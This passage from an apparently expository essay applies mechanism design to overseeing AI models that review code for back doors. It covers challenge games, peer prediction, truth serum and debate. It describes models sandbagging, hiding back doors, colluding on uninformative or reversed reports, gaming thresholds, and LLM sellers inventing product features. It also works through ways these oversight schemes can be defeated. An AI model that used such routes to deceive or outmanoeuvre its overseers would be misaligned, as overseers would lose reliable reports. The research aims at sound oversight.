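| Both "safe" | 10, 0 | 10, 0.1 |
| A "safe", B "flawed" | −10, 0.1 | −10, 0 |
| A "flawed", B "safe" | −20, 10 | −20, 10.1 |

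A's payoffs are the same in both columns, and B's differ only by the 0.1 for honesty. Whatever A reports, B does better by telling the truth, so A can expect B to do so. If the program is flawed, A gets 0 for reporting "flawed" and −10 for reporting "safe". If the program is safe, A gets 10 for reporting "safe" and −20 for reporting "flawed". A therefore tells the truth too. Without the 0.1, B would be indifferent between its two reports, and both models could lie in equilibrium.

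The reasoning takes only two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated strategies. Kartik and colleagues point out that a small amount of doubt about the state therefore creates no unwanted outcomes, unlike in Moore and Repullo's mechanisms. The judge needs to know that the witness has some preference for honesty and that the fine exceeds anything the first claimant could gain by lying. He must also be able to punish the first claimant without affecting the witness, which they call *separable punishment*.

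An earlier version of the paper, by Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), shows why it helps to protect the witness from fines. In their example, three claimants each name one of three states. The judge acts on any report that at least two of them share, and fines everyone heavily if all three differ. If no one randomises, the only equilibrium is for all three to tell the truth. But suppose the true state is 1, the claimants are indifferent between the outcomes for states 2 and 3, and claimant 3 names state 2. The other two may then each toss a coin between states 2 and 3. If either told the truth instead, there would be an even chance that all three reports differed and everyone was fined heavily, so a slight preference for honesty would not be enough to make them honest.

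Even in the two-claimant version, A has to rely on 0.1 points to determine B's report. With a fine of 20, A does better by admitting the flaw only if it estimates that B is more than 75% likely to be honest. Raising the fine to 100 lowers the threshold to 55%, but no fine can bring it below 50%.

A small amount of spite could also outweigh the preference for honesty. If the program is safe and A says so, B can make A lose 20 points by lying, while losing only 0.1 itself. That is like giving up half a cent for each dollar of damage, far less than the Melbourne buyers would probably have paid for revenge.

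A model that meets the same rival many times might also gain from a reputation for always saying "flawed". If A believed B's reputation, A would report "flawed" too, even when the program was safe, to avoid the fine. B would then get 10 points instead of 0.1. The overseer could instead choose a witness with no stake in the answer, but A could then bribe that witness with anything worth more than 0.1 points.

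Among people, some preference for honesty is plausible, as the Melbourne experiment suggested. Whether AI models have a similar preference is an empirical question.

### Evidence that a claimant would rather withhold

A claimant can say anything in either state, but may be able to prove something in only one. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises on purpose.

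A back door creates the same asymmetry. A can demonstrate it by entering the secret input that opens it, but only if the back door exists. But A wants the overseer to accept "safe", so it doesn't want to reveal the input. If the overseer asked for it, A could reply that there was nothing to show.

Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism gives A a reason to reveal it:

1. A reports "safe" or "flawed", and the overseer will accept that answer whatever happens next.
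2. B agrees or challenges. If it agrees, the game ends.
3. After a challenge, A may demonstrate the back door. It pays 20 points if it does and 21 if it doesn't. B receives 20 points if A said "safe" and then demonstrated the back door, or said "flawed" and didn't. Otherwise, B pays 20.

The table assumes that A demonstrates the back door after a challenge if there is one, since this saves it a point.

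| Course of play | Program is flawed | Program is safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe", no challenge | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| "Safe", challenged | −10, 20 | −11, −20 |
| "Flawed", no challenge | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Flawed", challenged | −20, −10 | −21, 30 |

If the program is flawed, B would challenge a report of "safe", because A would then reveal the back door and B would gain 20. A therefore admits the flaw, which leaves it with 0 instead of −10. If the program is safe, B would lose by challenging a true report, so A says "safe" and gets its 10 points. In equilibrium, nobody is fined and the overseer never sees the evidence. B has no evidence of its own, but it has to know whether the back door exists.

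The first step awkwardly commits the overseer to accepting "safe" even after seeing the back door, because otherwise A would keep it hidden. If the overseer followed the evidence, A would get −20 for revealing the back door and −11 for staying silent. The extra penalty for silence would have to rise from 1 point to more than 10 to make A reveal it.

The result can hold even if evidence can be forged. Suppose A could fake a back door in a safe program, but the effort would be as bad for A as losing 2 points. Faking it after a challenge would save A only 1 point, so A wouldn't do it. But if forgery took no effort, A would produce a back door whether the program was safe or flawed. B would then gain by challenging any report of "safe", so A would say "flawed" even about a safe program.

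Honest disclosure may also hurt a claimant. If A expected its developers to retrain it for building a back door, and minded this as much as losing 5 points, it would not reveal the back door to save 1 point. The extra charge must be greater than the loss from revealing genuine evidence and less than the loss from forging it, so the overseer needs some idea of both.

### What the evidence must distinguish

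Ben-Porath and Lipman's general condition, *measurability*, requires that if the judge wants different outcomes in two states, at least one claimant has different evidence available in those states. This condition is necessary when the claimants' preferences don't depend on the state. It is also sufficient with two or more claimants, whatever they want, if the judge can impose large enough fines. With three or more, arbitrarily small payments are enough if everyone can present all their evidence at once, although the mechanism again uses a contest over large numbers.

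In *Direct implementation with evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024) later showed that the judge doesn't need a sequence of moves. Under the same condition, a mechanism that directly asks two claimants for the state and their evidence works in Nash equilibrium, even if the claimants randomise. It uses payments only out of equilibrium.

In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2011) treated hard evidence and a preference for honesty as two cases of one theory. In that theory, sending a message or document can lower the sender's utility by an amount that may depend on the state. Presenting hard evidence leaves utility unchanged if the evidence is genuine and lowers it prohibitively if the evidence is false, while a preference for honesty means that every lie lowers utility very slightly. Either can give a claimant a reason to dissent from a false report that she would otherwise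 accept.

In one of Kartik and Tercieux's examples, workers share a fixed sum according to what each has produced. A worker can hide some of her output but can't display more than she has. If the workers' reports overstate her output, she can't display enough goods to support them. If the reports understate it, she can display the rest, but the judge must offer her a reward for doing so. Kartik and Tercieux show that this works if no worker is ever due the whole sum, because each could then gain from a larger share.

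If a report already gives a claimant her favourite outcome, the judge cannot reward her for disproving it. So in a game with simultaneous reports, if the overseer can offer A nothing better than having "safe" accepted, it cannot get A to expose the back door. Ben-Porath and Lipman's sequential design avoids this problem because A decides whether to show the evidence only after B has challenged, when A owes a fine whether or not it shows the evidence.

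A signal that is easier for the right claimant to produce may not be enough. Kartik and Tercieux consider an employer who wants to hire the ablest worker, where education is useful only because able people find it easier. The employer does not want anyone to waste money on education in equilibrium. But if the workers exaggerate somebody's ability, education can't expose the lie, because a less able worker finds it even harder to acquire. The employer therefore can't implement the rule if nobody is to spend money on education in equilibrium.

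### Models that can hide what they can do

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the logic of one-sided evidence to an AI model's own abilities. In the paper's terms, a model can conceal capabilities by deliberately failing a test (known as *sandbagging*), but it can't counterfeit capabilities it lacks. This assumes a sound test, since a weak model that had seen the answers could appear capable.

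In their example, the overseer doesn't know how capable the model is or how far its aims are from the overseer's. The overseer tests it and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models have aims closer to the overseer's, testing works as well as knowing both facts. The overseer can give more freedom to models that pass harder tests, because a capable model has no reason to fail and a less capable one, whose aims are further from the overseer's, can't pass.

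If more capable models have aims further from the overseer's, testing achieves nothing. The overseer would want to restrict the strongest models most, so they would imitate weaker ones to gain more freedom. The best policy is then to permit the same actions whatever the test results. One-sided evidence helps only if the claimant that holds it expects to benefit from showing it or to lose by withholding it.

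Bergemann and colleagues mostly ask for partial implementation. They leave full implementation to future work and mention collusion between models as one reason to pursue it. Their results therefore do not rule out the bad equilibria that most mechanisms for Solomon's dispute aim to remove.

### A stake in what happens

The mother in Solomon's story cares what happens to her son, so she needs neither a preference for honesty nor proof. An AI model might similarly care whether people run a dangerous program. Even a weak concern could be enough for a challenge mechanism to work.

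Suppose A still gets 10 points if the overseer accepts "safe", but dislikes the overseer running a flawed program as much as losing 4 points. A would still rather deceive the overseer, since 10 − 4 is more than 0. The overseer can expose the lie by changing the final choice in the challenge game. After a challenge, A loses 20 points as its fine, then chooses either to have the overseer run the program or to give up another 2 points to have it scrapped.

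If the program is safe, A lets it run, because A would lose 2 points for nothing by scrapping it. If the program is flawed, A gives up the 2 points to avoid losing 4. B therefore challenges only a false report. Lying would leave A with −22, so A withdraws and gets 0. The overseer needs to know a number of points that A would give up to stop a flawed program but not a safe one, but doesn't need A to care more about safety than about winning.

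A claimant's concern for the outcome is different from its willingness to help the other claimants. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) studied players who choose their moves to benefit one another, which they call strategic altruism. In a *Berge equilibrium*, no player would get a better outcome if the other players jointly changed their messages. Strategic altruism changes how people play but not how they rank the outcomes.

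They proved that when players have this kind of altruism, a judge can implement only some of the rules that the judge could implement in Nash equilibrium with self-interested players. If players may rank the outcomes in any strict order, and the judge never wants an outcome when everyone prefers another, the only rules the judge can implement are those that always give the same player her favourite outcome.

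One of their examples has three players who rank the outcomes a, b and c as follows.

| Player | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b |
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |

The judge accepts either a or b, the favourites of players 2 and 3. Self-interested players can produce these outcomes if player 1 names which of the other two chooses. For strategic altruists, a mechanism would need one Berge equilibrium that gives b and another that gives a. Player 1 ranks b last, so any change from b would help her, and her message in the first equilibrium must therefore guarantee b whatever the others send. Player 3 ranks a last, so player 3's message in the second equilibrium must likewise guarantee a. If player 1 sent the first message and player 3 the second, the outcome would have to be both b and a, so no such mechanism exists.

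Partial honesty, by contrast, generally expands the set of rules the judge can implement. Strategic altruism would not help with the two models unless the truth affected their preferences or possible messages. If neither depends on the back door, the game has the same Berge equilibria in both states, just as it has the same Nash equilibria.

### Debate and a judge who can check arguments

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The debaters may care only about winning, as A and B do, but the judge examines their arguments, so the same claim can lead to different verdicts in different states. If B says that line 40 of the program accepts a secret password, the judge can read line 40. The impossibility proof assumes that the same messages always lead to the same outcome, so it no longer applies.

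Debate works only if the judge can find something in the true side's case that the false side can't match. If the judge finds both sides equally convincing whichever is right, the game is again the same in both states. A debate judge also has to assess the arguments every time, whereas the overseer in the evidence mechanism has to be able to recognise one decisive demonstration, which never occurs in equilibrium.

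An opponent can know that an argument is false and still find it hard to expose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a question into many smaller ones and answers only one wrongly. Finding the wrong answer may take more computation than either debater can manage. The opponent then knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge where the mistake is. In the economists' terms, the opponent is a claimant B who knows the state but has no evidence.

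Under the proposed remedy, the opponent estimates how likely each smaller answer is to be right, so it no longer has to identify the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts this as progress on the problem. Theorists in this field use computational complexity to define what a limited judge can verify, then look for debate rules under which the judge provably reaches the right answer.

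How much debate helps depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate. When the judges were language models weaker than the debaters, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines, and in most settings these judges did not gain as humans did.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges. In its experiments, one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree, whereas some earlier experiments told models which side to defend. The two results are compatible if critics help weak judges on some tasks and mislead them on others, but they give an overseer little reason to assume that a critic will help any particular weak judge.

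A debater's own beliefs may also affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found that they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If this also holds for questions of fact, a model that knows the truth may argue less well for a lie, even if it wants to win just as much. But a model that believes something false would have the same advantage when arguing for it.

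## Scoring and rewarding AI models against one another, 2004 to 2026

If two AI models' only goal is to have their answers accepted, their preferences don't depend on whether a program contains a back door, but their expectations about each other's findings may. A model that has found the back door has evidence about what another reviewer probably found, and an overseer can design rewards that depend on those expectations.

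Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005 as a way to pay for feedback that nobody can check. The judge treats each report as a forecast of what somebody else will report, and pays more for a better forecast. Peer prediction is meant for claimants who each have only part of the relevant information. Most mechanisms for Solomon's dispute require claimants to know the facts, and can fail when claimants have even small doubts.

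### How a report becomes a forecast

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two types of private information, H and L, that can be applied to reviewing programs. Suppose two models review a program that is equally likely to be safe or to have a back door. If the program is safe, neither model finds anything. If it has a back door, exactly one model finds it, and each is equally likely to do so. A model that found nothing is type H, and a model that found the back door is type L.

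Out of 100 programs, a given model finds nothing in the 50 safe ones and in 25 of the flawed ones. A type H model therefore assigns a two-thirds probability to the other model having found nothing either. A type L model assigns a probability of 1 to the other having found nothing.

Each model reports "clear" or "flaw". The overseer treats "clear" as a forecast that the other model will say "clear" with probability 2/3 and "flaw" with probability 1/3. It treats "flaw" as a forecast that the other model will certainly say "clear". Each model's score is twice the forecast probability of the other model's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the two forecast probabilities. Under this rule, called a quadratic score, forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. For example, if both models say "clear", each scores 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

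| Own report | Other says "clear" | Other says "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Flaw" | 1 | −1 |

If the other model tells the truth, a type H model's expected reward is 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from honesty and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. A type L model's expected reward is 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Each type loses 2/9 by lying, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

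In the example, the models also act. Each can run the program or hold it back, and gets a point for running it whether it is safe or flawed. The overseer wants both models to run the program if it is safe and neither to run it if it is flawed. It tells them what to do based on their reports, deducts the point for running the program, and imposes an unlimited penalty if either disobeys. These steps leave only the score to influence what the models report.

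An overseer with limited rewards has to make the score outweigh what the models gain by lying. Suppose it runs the program whenever both models say "clear", and each model then gets 10 points. A model that found the back door would gain 10 points by hiding it and lose only 2/9 of a point on the score, so the overseer would have to multiply the scores by at least 45 to keep that model honest.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this approach can implement any rule that the models are able to carry out, if each type has different beliefs about the other models. The theorem requires unbounded rewards, because the score must outweigh every possible gain from lying. It also requires the designer to know what each type believes. In the program review, the overseer must know the two-thirds figure and will set the wrong scores if the models believe something else.

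The designer of the 2005 mechanism must similarly know beforehand how the claimants' signals are correlated, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. That may be realistic for a test that reviewers have taken thousands of times on programs with known flaws, but it is much less realistic for a new kind of question that only the models can answer.

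### Reports that ignore the truth

The program review has another equilibrium, in which one model always says "flaw" and the other always says "clear". The model that says "flaw" gets 1 every time and would get 7/9 by switching. The other gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching. Neither model's report depends on what it found, and the overseer never runs a safe program. The model that always says "flaw" does better than it would if both were honest, when it would average 2/3.

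Changing the scores can't remove every equilibrium in which the models ignore their findings. If the other model's reports have nothing to do with the program, a model can't use its own findings to predict them. It can ignore those findings and choose its reports using only the table of payments. The game defined by that table has at least one Nash equilibrium if the number of possible reports is finite, though the models may have to randomise. Full implementation is therefore impossible in peer prediction, as it is for claimants whose wants and messages don't depend on the truth. The theorem of Bergemann and colleagues guarantees only that honesty is one of the equilibria.

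Sometimes both models score higher in the useless equilibrium than they would by reporting honestly. If safe and flawed programs are equally common, and each model independently judges 80% of programs correctly, their findings match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Under the quadratic score, a matching report then scores about 0.80 and a different one about 0.08, so two honest models average 0.56 each. If both always report "safe", they always match and score 0.80 each. If both reverse every report, they match as often as honest models do and average the same 0.56.

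If both models know the truth for certain, as the women in Solomon's dispute did, each expects a perfect match. The score is then 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, so a lie they agree on scores the same as the truth. Peer prediction therefore helps the overseer least in this case.

### Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, published in 2004, works without the designer knowing what people believe. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) give the formula in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Anyone who gives answer k receives an information score of log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ), where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who give that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions for that share. A second score penalises each prediction according to how far it is from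 the actual shares.

Suppose 40% of reviewers say that a program is flawed, while the average prediction was 30%. Each reviewer who said "flawed" scores log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, and each who said "safe" scores log(0.6/0.7), or about −0.15. The rule rewards answers that are more common than predicted, even if they are in the minority.

A reviewer who thinks the program is flawed takes her own opinion as evidence that others think so too. She therefore expects "flawed" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and expects to earn the most by saying so. Prelec proved that truth-telling is an equilibrium when the number of respondents is very large. His proof doesn't cover a dispute between two claimants, although later versions of the method work for small groups.

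The group can no longer gain by all giving the same answer. If everyone says "safe" and predicts that everyone will, x̄ and ȳ are both 1 and the information score is zero. Mytsyk and colleagues prove more generally that a group can't raise its information score above the truthful level by agreeing on a common rule for answering. But it can match that level, because every score stays the same if everyone swaps "safe" and "flawed" in both answers and predictions.

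### A small model as scorer

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a separate AI model, the expert, to supply the beliefs that peer prediction needs. For every pair of participants, the expert estimates the probability that the first will give its actual answer, then estimates it again after reading the second's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, about 1.4. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.7.

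When the participants and the expert have the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. A second theorem shows that when participants have different beliefs, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all from the same population.

The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects, and models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first used 50,000 false answers to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers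 worked less well.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish models told to be honest from copies told to deceive. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction distinguished them better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. They argue that a capable expert can often work out the answer alone, so reading a participant's answer changes its estimates little. A weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer improves its estimates more and a deceptive one worsens them more.

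Size doesn't explain everything, though. The next table shows how often the honest copy outscored the deceptive one in some of their other tests, where chance would give 50%.

| Expert | 360 million parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million | 54% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 65% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% | 75% | 74% |

The columns give the size of the participants (SmolLM in the first column and Qwen2.5 in the others). The smallest expert did best with much larger participants, as expected from the explanation. But the expert with 3 billion parameters did worse than chance with participants about twice its size, and the largest expert did well with copies of itself. An overseer would need to test several experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

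The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The most worrying result is that, with four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive models scored above honest ones when two or three of the four were deceptive. A single deceptive model scored below the honest ones. With an expert of 360 million parameters, results were mixed only when three participants were deceptive. Even in that group, a participant generally raised its own score by switching to honesty, so the shared deception was not an equilibrium.

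Most of these tests show that the score can detect honesty. They don't test whether it gives participants an incentive to be honest, because the participants were following instructions rather than trying to raise their scores. The training experiment comes closer to testing the incentive. But Qiu and colleagues collected and scored the pairs of answers before training began, so the model could not try new answers and discover a lie that scored well.

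### A high average or a high rank

Peer prediction theorems usually show that honesty gives the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is enough to motivate honesty only if a claimant's payoff rises in proportion to its score. A student who needs a certain mark for an A may prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of a very high one.

Peer Truth Serum gives two reviewers no reward when their reports differ, and a larger reward for agreeing on a rare answer than on a common one. Suppose each reviewer finds a flaw in 20% of programs, and both find one in 12%. Agreeing on "flaw" earns each reviewer 1/0.2 = 5, and agreeing on "safe" earns 1/0.8 = 1.25. Both find nothing in 72% of programs, so if both report honestly, each earns an average of 0.12 × 5 + 0.72 × 1.25 = 1.5. A reviewer who always reports "flaw" while the other is honest averages only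 0.2 × 5 = 1, but gets the top score of 5 on 20% of programs, compared with 12% when both are honest.

This matters for AI models because many training methods use rankings. Qiu and colleagues' method takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question and ignores how far apart their scores are. A theorem about average scores doesn't guarantee that honest answers will get the highest score most often.

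Zhang and colleagues' simplest remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, an honest reviewer would have a 1.5/5 = 30% chance of winning and one who always says "flaw" would have a 20% chance. Anyone who wants the prize then prefers to be honest. But a lottery makes each reward much more random, so the rewards measure less accurately how informative the reports were. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers some of that accuracy.

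### Scores from many tasks

Another way to discourage useless reports is to compare claimants across many questions. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model generates answers and several others, built from different base models, label each answer correct or incorrect. The system rewards each labeller according to how its labels compare with those of the others, then uses the majority label to guide the generator. This requires neither the right answers nor retraining any of the models.

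For each pair of labellers, the system splits the tasks into two halves and counts how often each combination of labels occurs in each half. Suppose that in one half both say "correct" on four tasks, both say "incorrect" on four, and they differ once in each direction. The system multiplies the two agreement counts and subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, which gives 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, the determinant of the table of counts. If the other half gives the same result, each labeller earns 15 × 15 = 225 from the pairing.

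A labeller that always gives the label "correct" has no "incorrect" labels to match, so its determinant is zero and it receives no payment. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, honest labelling maximises a labeller's expected payment, whatever the others do.

However, a labeller that reverses every label earns as much as an honest one. The reversal changes each determinant from 15 to −15, and the product is still 225. The system therefore can't distinguish the two labellers from their payments alone. To deal with this, it starts each labeller near a truthful way of answering and keeps later changes small. That is reasonable if the models begin honest, but whether they do is part of what a judge in Solomon's position wants to establish.

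Chen and colleagues report that the system improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods in experiments on science and general knowledge questions. Models with 7 billion parameters matched or outperformed some with 65 billion. These gains don't isolate the effect of the payments, because combining the judgments of several different models can also improve accuracy.

### Truth serum for AI models

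Truth serum may be no more accurate than a simple vote when the aim is only to combine several models' judgments. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu asked four language models to judge 871 code review items and to predict each other's answers. Every version of truth serum was less accurate than a majority vote, by about one percentage point. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

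Truth serum did better at showing how far to trust an answer. It reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21 to 32% compared with majority voting. Liu therefore recommends using it to estimate uncertainty rather than to replace the vote. One reason Liu gives for the lower accuracy is that the models were not strategic agents. Truth serum was designed to reward honest answers, but Liu used it only to choose between answers the models had already given.

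Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum as a training reward to try to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each true-or-false question, the prompt included the user's opinion, and the model produced a group of responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how the rest of the group would answer. Training then reinforced the responses with higher truth serum scores.

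After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The truth serum reward worked as well as a reward based on the correct answers, but it required much more computing than the other ways of reducing sycophancy that Mytsyk and colleagues tested.

The model may not have become honest for the reason the theory gives. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained with three other peer prediction mechanisms, all of which have truth-telling as an equilibrium. Peer Truth Serum also reduced sycophancy, but two versions of a truth serum designed for small groups did not. The two mechanisms that reduced sycophancy both give larger rewards for rarer answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that these larger rewards made the difference. They call this a conjecture, since they tested only four mechanisms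 on one dataset. If they are right, the method might work less well where rare answers are mostly mistakes.

This experiment also had no rival claimants, because the group consisted of one model's responses to the same prompt. The score measured what that model believed, so if the model confidently believed something false, an honest report would be false too.

### Complaints in place of peers

Sometimes the judge can't check a claim but later receives a weak sign of whether it was true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied online shops in which AI models write the product descriptions. The platform can't tell whether a jacket is waterproof, but it can count complaints. Unlike a peer's report, a complaint depends partly on the truth, because misled buyers are more likely to complain.

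One simulated market used real product catalogues and four language models as sellers. Telling a model to be honest achieved little when it had to compete, and 63% to 80% of the features it added to its listings were false even with that instruction. When the same four models acted as buyers, they nearly always preferred a listing with several invented features to an honest one for the same product.

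Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, and with it the seller's future sales. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the penalty ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. Above that level, it grows with the complaint rate and with the seller's reputation. For the same excess complaints, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation, because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims.

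Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, but lost 9% of them under a flat penalty that made no allowance for mistaken complaints. Buyers were also better off, partly because dishonest sellers lost reputation and sold less.

However, the penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the system also added a short note after each loss of reputation, telling them to reconsider whatever might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty or false claims. When it stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A note of the same length about something else had no effect. Explaining in the instructions that false claims would reduce sales wasn't enough either. The models often mentioned the risk in their reasoning,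 but about half the features they added were still false.

A seller can also limit its lying to stay just below the 7.5% threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational seller doing this would mislead 2.3% of buyers. This share rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common, because the threshold has to rise with them. When the models were told to stay just below the threshold, they lied too much and lost their reputations.

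### Models with opposite biases

An overseer may be able to use competition without scoring reports as forecasts. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, two models have access to the true state, but each is biased toward an action other than the right one. Suppose each estimates how many days a repair will take. Model A's target is an estimate 3 days too high, and model B's is 3 days too low. Each model's loss is the square of the distance between its own estimate and its target. The overseer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are.

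The overseer makes each model's reward depend on the other's estimate. It can subtract 4.5 times the square of the gap between their estimates from each model's reward. In the only equilibrium, A's estimate is 0.3 days too high and B's is 0.3 days too low. If A raised its estimate further, the added penalty would exceed the gain from moving closer to the estimate it is biased toward. Raising the multiplier to 49.5 reduces the errors to 0.03 days.

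A penalty for disagreement leads the two models to the truth only because their biases are equal and opposite. If both were biased 3 days upward, they would agree on an estimate 3 days too high and incur no penalty. If one were biased 3 days upward and the other 1 day downward, their estimates would be 1.2 and 0.8 days too high.

Bergemann and colleagues' general formula can handle unequal biases if the overseer knows what B's bias would be for every bias A might have, and if B's bias falls steadily as A's rises. The gap between the two estimates then reveals both biases, and the rewards cancel them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium for each pair of biases, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the models choosing a good one. Designing such rewards for biases with no known relationship is an open problem.

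These models also differ from two whose only goal is to have their answers accepted. If the repair takes 10 days, A's preferred answer is 13, and if it takes 20, A's preferred answer is 23. A's preference depends on the truth, as did the preferences of the mother in Solomon's story and the buyer with a good item.

### Competing for the user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption about how biases relate. It studies a user who consults several AI models, none of which shares her goals, and assumes that some weighted average of the models' goals is close to hers. In one example, the user is a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a particular company's drugs.

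Suppose drug X would benefit a patient by 6 points and drug Y by 4. The model from X's manufacturer overstates X's benefit by 3 points and understates Y's by 3, and the model from Y's manufacturer does the reverse.

| Prescription | Benefit to patient | Value to X's model | Value to Y's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Drug Y | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The average of the last two columns equals the benefit to the patient. If the doctor was wrongly prescribing Y, X's model would gain by giving her the information that changed her mind. If she was prescribing X to patients who needed Y, the other model would gain by correcting her.

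Collina and colleagues turn this into a proof for every Nash equilibrium. Suppose the doctor does worse than she would with a model that fully shared her goals. Any company could replace its model with one that behaved that way, and the doctor would make better choices. In equilibrium no company gains by doing so, so her better choices would not raise any company's payoff or the weighted average of their payoffs. But that average matches the doctor's payoff, which would rise, so the original situation can't be an equilibrium. If the match is off by at most ε, the doctor's payoff is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a model that fully shared her goals.

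The result fails if the same bias affects every model. If both advisers came from X's manufacturer, no weighted average would match the patient's interests, and neither adviser would have a reason to recommend Y.

The proof also assumes that the doctor can recognise a better adviser when one appears. In the model, each company commits to how its AI will behave, and the doctor knows these commitments before she consults any of the AIs. In one version, she compares how useful each AI would be across her typical cases and then uses only the best. The two women before Solomon could not commit to honesty in a way that he could see. An overseer that never learns which answers were right would also find it hard to compare models in this way.

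Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable averages exist. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking a language model to rate films as an average viewer would, and compared the ratings with those of real people. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single variation, while a simple average did worse than that variation. In a similar test on 1,000 moral judgments, the reduction was about 52%, but the target was the same model's answers to the original prompt, not human opinion. They used the human ratings to find suitable weights, but their theorem requires only that such weights exist, not that the user know them.

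Collina and colleagues also used a computer to calculate the equilibria of small games with up to six advisers, each represented by a table of payoffs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second adviser helped her considerably. They acknowledge that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler settings, and say an important next step is to design rules that don't depend on AI models finding one.

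## Whether AI models meet the assumptions

Mechanisms for Solomon's dispute assume that claimants have settled preferences, expect the judge to follow the rules and can predict what a rival will do. Students in the laboratory often failed to meet these assumptions, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models fail to meet them in different ways. The AI experiments used other games and tasks that depend on the same assumptions. None had language models play a mechanism for Solomon's dispute or Moore and Repullo's challenge design.

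### Stable preferences and beliefs

In a challenge mechanism, the judge exposes a liar by offering the claimant a choice between two options. This works only if the claimant chooses according to stable preferences, which some small models don't do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games against copies of themselves, with both players choosing A or B in each round. On average, they changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

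In one of the four games, choosing A gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Even in that game, two copies of Qwen 2.5 both switched their choice every round in 591 of the 600 times they played. A judge who relied on such a choice would learn more about the round number than about the state. When the models could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, they changed their choice only 18.9% of the time.

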